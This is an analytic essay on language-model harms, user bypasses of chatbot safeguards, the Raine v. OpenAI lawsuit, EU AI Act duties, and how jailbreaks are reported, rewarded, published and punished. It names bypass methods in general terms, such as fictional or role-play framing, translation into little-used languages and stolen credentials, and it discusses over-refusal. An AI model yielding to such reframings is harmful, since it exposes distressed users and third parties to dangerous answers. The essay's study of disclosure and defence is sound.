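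Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, false information, malicious use, harms from treating a chatbot as human, and wider economic and environmental effects. Only four of the 21 involve malicious use. They marked all four as "anticipated", whereas stereotyping and false information had already been observed. The 2025 espionage campaign and the criminals' logs that Cisco Talos found have since shown that some of the anticipated misuse is real. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used a later version of the list as the starting point for its own classification.

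Most of these concerns can arise with or without someone who intends harm, as examples adapted from the two 2021 papers show.

| Concern | Nobody intends harm | Somebody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A model writes about women doctors as if doctors were normally men | Extremists mass-produce posts to make recruits feel they have company |
| Privacy | A model repeats personal details from its training data | Someone questions the model to extract those details |
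| False information | A model gives bad medical or legal advice | Someone uses the model to write disinformation cheaply |
| Dependence | A user trusts a humanlike chatbot too much | An operator exploits that trust to draw out secrets |

A user can misuse a model only if a safeguard is missing or fails. Ordinary use can cause harm even when the safeguards work as designed, because they aren't meant to stop a plausible answer to a permitted question. More accurate models do not necessarily solve this problem. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Suppose people check every answer from the less accurate model and catch all its mistakes, but check none from the more accurate one. Only the more accurate model would mislead them, ten times in 1,000 answers.

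Reducing one harm can increase another. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalized groups. A developer that judged its safety work only by how well it stopped attackers could miss such side effects.

### When the user is the victim

Sorting harms by intent works badly when people get round a safeguard and hurt only themselves. Suppose a distressed person asks a chatbot about self-harm, and it refuses and gives a helpline number. The person then says the question is for a story. If the chatbot now gives the answer it withheld, the exchange meets the four conditions for a jailbreak, but it would be strange to call this person an attacker. They may have turned to the chatbot because they had come to depend on it. In that case dependence, a harm of ordinary use, led to the bypass.

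A novelist could send the same words for an innocent reason. Weidinger and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with fraud, since a request to imitate a famous journalist could be for entertainment or for a scam. One message may not reveal the user's purpose, but a long conversation often contains other evidence. A claim that a question is fictional should count for less if the user has spent the past month describing their own despair.

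Safeguards designed for attackers can be wrong for someone in crisis. Refusing the request and closing the account is a sensible response to a person planning a cyberattack, but it might leave a distressed person more isolated. The developer therefore has to decide what happens after the refusal, including whether the conversation continues and whether to involve another person.

### Responsibility after a bypass

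The argument for holding users responsible starts from their choices. The developer published its rules, the user accepted them, the model refused, and the user then lied to get an answer. We normally blame people for harm they cause by deception. The developer also cannot prevent every such case, because nobody knows how to make a model fully robust. If developers had to pay for every bypass, they might withdraw useful models or make them refuse so many requests that honest users suffered.

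Critics reply that a foreseeable bypass is a defect in the product. Medicine companies know that small children will try to open the bottle, whatever the label says, so a safe design includes a child-resistant cap. Developers likewise know that users will try to get past refusals, since they test for this and publish the results. A rule in the terms of use offers little protection if the developer knows that many people will ignore it.

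Foreseeability cannot be the whole test, though, because every developer can foresee that someone will jailbreak its model. What matters is whether the developer did enough about it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for negligence in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an extra check on a chatbot would cost $2 million a year and prevent 1,000 frauds averaging $5,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving out the check is careless. If the check also blocked harmless requests worth $4 million to users, the burden would be $6 million and leaving it out would be reasonable. Over-refusal thus affects who is responsible as well as how useful the product is. The hard part is estimating these quantities, especially for rare disasters and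 for harms that have no sensible price.

Responsibility can also be shared. California courts can reduce an injured person's damages in proportion to their share of the fault, so a user's deception might reduce what a developer owes without excusing the developer completely.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it, gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him.

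The complaint relies on California's two tests for defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". It fails the second if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines say that GPT-4o fails both. They also say that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material automatically, yet it did not end conversations about self-harm. They accuse the company of failing to warn users and parents of several dangers, including how easily someone could get round the safety features. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, the lawsuit cites role-playing as a fictional character as one simple workaround.

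OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken the terms of use and deliberately bypassed the safety filters by repeatedly disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Its rules prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and required parental consent for users under 18. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

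PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's blaming Adam for breaking its terms. The objection is reasonable, because teenagers often ignore terms of use, so a rule against a dangerous use is weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable. The 100 referrals are a better defence, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked. But a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between.

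Two of the family's allegations weaken the defence that Adam disguised his intentions. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but no safety mechanism ended the conversations or notified his parents. If so, he may have got past the model's refusals without hiding the danger from the company's other systems. The family also compares two safety tests of GPT-4o, which scored 100 percent on self-harm when tested with single questions but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later used conversations with several turns. A teenager who relied on a chatbot would be likely to have long conversations with it. Whether a different design would have saved him is a separate question, and answering it would require the full transcripts and knowledge of the rest of his life.

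The case is still far from settling these questions. In February 2026, a judge coordinated it with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), paused all 12 until a coordinating trial judge took over. By a hearing on 24 July, there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last years. In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to be added to the coordinated cases.

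National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Those theories may not fit. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, covers defective products, and the Raines' complaint asserts that ChatGPT is one. If the court decides that a chatbot is a service, the family would have to rely more on its negligence claims.

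### Victims who never used the model

The terms-of-use defence does not work against a victim who never accepted the terms. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

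The dispute is again about foreseeability, but of a different kind. A developer with more than a billion users can be nearly certain that some of them are planning violence, yet be unable to tell which ones. How much it can know about a particular user depends partly on its monitoring. If the law held companies responsible only for dangers they had noticed, they would have a reason to monitor less. A duty to take reasonable steps to notice dangers would avoid this, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone who has done nothing wrong.

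State governments have taken another approach. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. The complaints mention guardrails that users can easily circumvent, poor medical and tax advice, encouragement of delusions and the collection of children's data. A weak safeguard matters here partly as evidence that the company misled the public. That gives developers a good reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but it puts less pressure on a company that promises nothing about safety. Rules about honest marketing therefore cannot replace rules about the product itself.

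### Businesses that build on another company's model

Weidinger and colleagues placed much of the responsibility for reducing risks on the organizations that develop models. They pointed out that few outsiders could examine the models, that research quickly became products, and that the same organizations often built both the model and its applications. The last point is less true today, because millions of businesses use models they did not train.

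Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on another company's model, and a child gets it to produce dangerous advice. The model's developer chose the safety training and knows far more about how it fails. But the tutoring company chose to offer the model to children, wrote the system prompt, and decided whether to add a classifier or let a teacher see the conversations. It makes sense to hold each company responsible for what it controlled and could reasonably have known. The developer should bear more of the blame if it concealed a known weakness, and less if the tutoring company ignored a clear warning against use by children.

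The injured child's family may not know which company was at fault. American product law often lets an injured person sue the seller of a defective product as well as its manufacturer, and leaves the companies to divide the cost between them. This helps victims but is hard on small businesses, which can seldom inspect a closed model or negotiate with its developer. The developer's contract may make this worse if it requires customers to cover the developer's losses.

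The EU AI Act addresses part of this imbalance by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. A business that heavily modifies a model can take on a developer's duties. Under European Commission guidelines, the usual threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model, so the tutoring company would not reach it by writing a system prompt or by ordinary fine-tuning.

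### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

A lawsuit usually follows an injury, whereas the AI Act requires developers to take precautions beforehand. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

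A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet these duties. Those that do not sign it must show compliance in another way. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure and names jailbreaking as an example. A successful jailbreak is therefore not automatically a violation. Regulators would ask whether the developer had looked for such weaknesses and reduced the risk to an acceptable level, much as a court in a negligence case would ask whether it had done enough.

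The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Two of these mainly involve attackers. The harm the Raines allege fits the list less well, because "systemic" refers to large-scale effects, not a single death. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so a pattern of similar harm among many users might qualify.

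A separate EU directive on product liability covers compensation for individuals and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, the point still in dispute in California. A company's liability may be reduced if the injured person was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party's actions also contributed to the damage. A distressed user who got round a refusal might therefore receive less compensation than a stranger harmed by someone else's jailbreak. Either claimant would still have to show that the product was defective.

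### Who may decide what a model refuses

All these rules depend on someone having decided what a model should refuse. The developer usually decides, and its policy affects hundreds of millions of people who had no say in it. Bender and colleagues warned that such decisions are political even when they look technical. Men and women, for example, judge online sexual harassment differently, so an algorithm's definition of inappropriate sexual language will match some people's judgments and conflict with others'.

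"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes how a crude filter can exclude people. The makers of one large training dataset discarded every web page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This probably removed much pornography and some hate speech, but it also reduced the influence of websites built by and for LGBTQ people. The filter was applied to training data, but a refusal policy based on similar words could turn away the same people when they asked for help.

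Critics first object that restricting models is paternalistic. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. On this view, a model may refuse to help with a bomb but should answer an adult who wants frank information about a drug's risks. Mill exempted children, and a person in an acute crisis is arguably not making the settled choice he wanted to protect. A developer that cannot tell who is asking will therefore either withhold information from some competent adults or give some children information that could harm them.

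Restriction can also resemble censorship. A company that declines to write something doesn't stop anyone else from writing it, just as a newspaper doesn't censor authors by rejecting their articles. But the comparison is less reassuring when a few companies supply the tool that much of the public uses to find information and write. If their models all refused to discuss a political scandal, it would remain legal to discuss but might become much harder to learn about.

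The third objection is that a clumsy restriction can burden legitimate users more than it burdens criminals. Security researchers, doctors and historians of terrorism need to ask questions that look dangerous, while criminals who are blocked may switch to another model.

The case for restriction is strongest when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and falls on people who never consented to it. Someone who cannot get an answer about growing a dangerous virus loses some time or knowledge, while the victims of an epidemic could lose their lives. Researchers with a good reason to ask can often prove who they are. This argument supports refusing a narrow range of requests from the general public, but it gives little support to refusing to write a crude joke or an unpopular opinion.

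Developers shouldn't necessarily make even the serious decisions alone. They know the most about their models, but they also want to avoid scandals and keep customers. Elected governments have more democratic authority, but they may act in secret, as the US government largely did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. Some governments would also use the power to decide to suppress criticism. Leaving the choice to users respects their freedom but doesn't protect third parties.

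A reasonable division of authority over restrictions would depend on who might be harmed. Legislatures could set minimum restrictions for grave dangers to others, under laws that courts can review. Developers and operators could choose stricter rules for their own products, and adults could adjust settings that mainly affect themselves. Weidinger and colleagues argue that deciding when a model is safe enough requires input from a wide range of people, including those it affects, and acknowledge that this raises the problem of how to settle disagreements. If the developer published its policy, people could at least see what they disagree with. It could still keep the exact workings of its classifiers secret, and it could let users challenge refusals.

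### Unequal protection

A policy that is fair on paper can still protect people unequally, because safety training often works less well in little-used languages. The 2021 papers dealt mainly with how useful models are in different languages. Bender and colleagues asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to suffer environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. Weidinger and colleagues warned that businesses would build fewer good applications for groups that a model serves poorly. Where safeguards are also weak, the same people may get worse answers and less protection from harmful ones.

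An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose a safeguard fails in 1 percent of 990,000 risky conversations in English and in 10 percent of 10,000 in another language. The overall rate is 1.09 percent, close to the English rate, although speakers of the other language face ten times the risk.

When a model's safeguards are weak in one language, who suffers depends on the type of harm. A criminal can exploit the weakness by translating a request into that language, which may endanger people anywhere. But if a chatbot fails to recognize distress in the language, the harm falls on the people who speak it. A developer that cares only about attackers might block every sensitive request in the language, which would stop some criminals but also deny its speakers information that English speakers receive.

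A model that has learned the language from its training data will often answer in it even if the developer doesn't officially support it, so withholding official support doesn't avoid the problem. The fairer remedy is to pay fluent speakers to test the model, including how it responds to distress and whether it over-refuses, and to publish the results for each language. This costs more per user in a language with few speakers than in English, so the gap will probably remain if developers spend only in proportion to the number of users.

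## Reporting, publishing and punishing jailbreaks

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the developer, publish it, keep it secret or sell it. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced the same choice for decades, and the usual advice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software company in private and, to protect customers, waits to publish the details until the company has confirmed the flaw and released a patch. The finder also sets a deadline to give the company a reason to hurry, and publishes after it even if the company has done nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days.

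Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company normally aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Coordinated disclosure works best when a company can patch the flaw, only one company has to act, both sides can agree how serious the flaw is, and publication helps defenders more than attackers. Jailbreaks often don't meet these conditions.

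A software patch typically removes a specific mistake, and engineers can repeat the old attack to confirm that it no longer works. Retraining a model or a classifier only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and a reworded version may still get through. Fixing one jailbreak also leaves others. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks it learned about. Newer models do seem harder to jailbreak. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* counts 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and at least 11 for Fable 5, though the Fable 5 test ended early because the model was suspended.

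Developers disagree about how quickly they can fix a jailbreak. Google has said that such problems require long-term work across several disciplines. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, replies that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for some that have no quick fix.

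The second condition fails because jailbreaks can transfer between models. If a jailbreak works on models from three companies, a finder who warns only one leaves the other two exposed. Flaws in shared software components such as Log4j also affect many companies. For those flaws, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports since 1988, arranges fixes among all the companies affected. But no coordinator can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

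The severity of a jailbreak is harder to agree on than that of a software flaw, because the scales for rating jailbreaks are new and mostly drafts. In June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because Pliny had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Under the four conditions, getting past a refusal can be a jailbreak even if the answer is of little use to a criminal, so Anthropic's objection is really that this one was not serious.

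The last condition is the most doubtful. Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. One reason is that thousands of customers may have to install a patch and need to know why it is urgent. But when a company runs a model on its own computers, only that company can fix a jailbreak, so the exact prompt is of little use to customers and of great use to attackers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

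Customers and governments benefit from knowing that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how long the developer took to fix it. Whoever finds the jailbreak can publish all of this without revealing the prompt. Researchers building a defence may need the prompt, but a developer can share it with them privately.

### Where a finder can send a report

Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that the present system fails at the first step, because many people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. They write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad reply but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included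 redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response.

OpenAI and Anthropic do better. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore overstate the current problem at Anthropic when they say that someone outside the two companies' bounty programmes has no safe way to report a biological or chemical jailbreak directly. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone. It started that programme after the US government's intervention in June, which suggests that outside pressure works.

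Even finders with good contacts have little control over how developers respond to their reports. FAR.AI works with several developers but gets no guarantee that they will act on a finding, according to Gleave, and they set their own timetables for fixes. In software, finders limit this freedom by setting a deadline after which they will publish. A jailbreaker who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot do this, because the agreement forbids publication however long the developer takes.

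Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from inviting reports. A developer that ignored a warning will look worse in a negligence case than one that never heard of the problem. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite them but have no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits explains SpaceXAI's silence, which an understaffed safety team would also produce.

As a first step, they want developers to accept reports all year, publish how they grade them and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, a clearinghouse would grade each report and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would give the developers limited time to fix the problem, then help the finder publish. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. The tool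 is at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to respond.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce the danger by deleting prompts after a fix, but would then have less material for testing new models.

### Bounties and their conditions

A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. The main jailbreak bounty programmes differ in what they pay and what they let finders say afterwards.

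| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | Whether the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement required |
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing |

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty programme permanent in July and doubled the reward from $25,000. The earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the full $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Its confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

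Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, but the grading rubric is internal and Anthropic alone decides the awards.

These terms shift much of the risk to the finder. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,000, roughly the minimum FAR.AI estimated for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a finder would need at least a 28 percent chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 to break even, or a 40 percent chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000. Finders can earn far more from ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the highest rewards go to exceptional critical flaws in OpenAI's software. Finders can also enter contests. *AI security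 company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

Confidentiality has a good purpose, since a participant who posted a working biological jailbreak could endanger many people. It is harder to justify for general descriptions of jailbreaks the developer has fixed. Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it. These agreements may also prevent someone who finds a jailbreak from warning other developers. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to report separately to every affected AI company. The same approach would be sensible for jailbreaks.

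### Publishing or withholding

A rough calculation can show when publishing a jailbreak is justified. Suppose five criminals already have the jailbreak, and the developer will take 60 days to fix it after a private report. That allows 5 × 60 = 300 person-days of misuse. Suppose also that publication would give the jailbreak to another 2,000 people willing to misuse it, but would embarrass the developer into fixing it within two days. That allows 2,005 × 2 = 4,010 person-days, so the private report is much better. If 100 criminals already have the jailbreak, publication is better, because it allows 4,200 person-days of misuse while the private report allows 6,000.

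Publishing a jailbreak makes sense mainly when many attackers already know the method and public pressure would speed up the fix. If the developer has no quick fix, publication only adds attackers. This reasoning treats all misuse as equally harmful, although one successful biological attack could do more harm than thousands of rude jokes.

Pliny faced this choice in July 2026 and withheld what Pliny claimed was a universal jailbreak. If the claim was true, keeping the prompt private was probably right, because strangers could do the most harm with a method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous answers. But keeping it private also left the claim unverified. After the dispute over the June screenshots, outsiders had good reason to want evidence, and a developer had an obvious interest in doubting the claim. Pliny could have addressed both concerns by demonstrating the method privately to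 an independent tester, who could then confirm that it worked without revealing how.

A jailbreak that is withheld from the public also won't get fixed unless the developer learns about it. Someone who objects to confidentiality agreements might refuse to report it through a bounty programme that requires one. The developer could remove this obstacle with little effort by offering a second way to report, with no payment and no agreement.

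Publicizing a jailbreak can have effects the finder does not expect. 0DIN blames Pliny's June post for the suspension of Fable 5, although Anthropic traces the suspension to the Amazon report.

### Legal protection for testers

A tester who asks a model for forbidden material usually breaks the developer's usage policy, whatever the reason for asking. The developer can close the account and might sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would not sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend these testers' accounts for the testing. Independent reviewers or an appeals process would help decide who qualified for this protection.

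The threat of punishment under the present rules may prevent more honest testing than misuse. A university researcher has a job and a reputation to lose and may need the same account for other work, while a criminal using a stolen account has little to fear from a ban. If researchers are deterred, developers may remain unaware of jailbreaks that criminals already know.

Legal threats against researchers are well documented in conventional software security. *Research Threats*, an online archive, had listed 75 confirmed threats against good-faith researchers by July 2026. In May 2026, critics accused Microsoft of threatening a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse with a criminal investigation. The researcher had published unpatched Windows flaws along with code that exploited them, and Microsoft said this ignored its disclosure process. Such cases might make people who test AI models nervous,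 but they don't establish how often AI developers threaten people who report jailbreaks.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would use it too. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs, who falsely claimed permission, could also tell a developer that they were researchers. A technical safe harbour is the riskier of the two promises, because an account that stays open during a review can keep producing dangerous answers.

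A safe harbour can reduce this risk by protecting certain conduct regardless of label. It could require testers to register in advance, use a separate account, collect no more harmful material than they need as proof, and report promptly. It would cover only the testing, not what testers did with the answers. Someone who used a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers could still be prosecuted, whatever the developer had promised. However, requiring registration excludes people who want to remain anonymous, including some of the most skilled jailbreakers.

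Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist text, since that may not count as a security flaw.

A 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also proposed standard report forms, wider disclosure programmes and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that system.

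### Microsoft's case against sellers

Microsoft's best-known legal action over AI safeguards is a civil suit it filed in December 2024, in a federal court in Virginia, against a group it calls Storm-2139. It made the case public in January 2025 and the next month named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the group used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, got round the safeguards and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

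The company sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under laws on copyright protection measures, trademarks and racketeering. It also sued under Virginia law for interference with its property and contracts. None of these laws forbids jailbreaking itself. The computer fraud claim was relatively straightforward because the group had allegedly used other people's credentials.

A court might decide that someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account has broken a contract but not US anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this law does not cover a person who misuses information they are entitled to access. A copyright claim could in principle reach further, since it concerns getting past a technical barrier. But the barrier must protect a copyrighted work, and a model's refusal to explain a weapon probably does not.

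People have continued to sell jailbroken access. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Selling a jailbreak multiplies its harm because customers do not need the skill to find one themselves. Lawsuits can take away a seller's websites and payments, but they are slow and may achieve little against someone in a country that will not cooperate.

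### Research, protest and abuse

Suppose three people use the same prompt to get forbidden instructions for making a paper hat. The first saves just enough of the reply to prove that the prompt works, then reports the prompt. The second posts the reply publicly to argue that the ban on paper hats is foolish. The third sells the prompt to people who want to make hats.

A researcher, a seller and a protester can all use the same prompt, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A researcher can usually show a plan, a limited number of tests and a report to the developer. A seller has customers and may have stolen credentials. A protester acts openly and wants to change the developer's policy, which is a legitimate aim when the policy restricts lawful speech or information that adults are entitled to seek. That aim does not justify publishing a jailbreak for biological weapons, because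 strangers would bear the risk and the protester could make the same point just as well with a harmless example.

A researcher whose report goes unanswered for six months may publish the jailbreak in frustration, and a criminal may then use it. It would be unfair to treat that researcher like Storm-2139, but the published prompt is just as dangerous despite the researcher's good intentions. A developer or court should ask what the researcher released, how much harm it could foreseeably do, and whether there was a safer way to get the developer's attention. It is harder to fault the researcher on the last point if the developer offered no working way to report jailbreaks.
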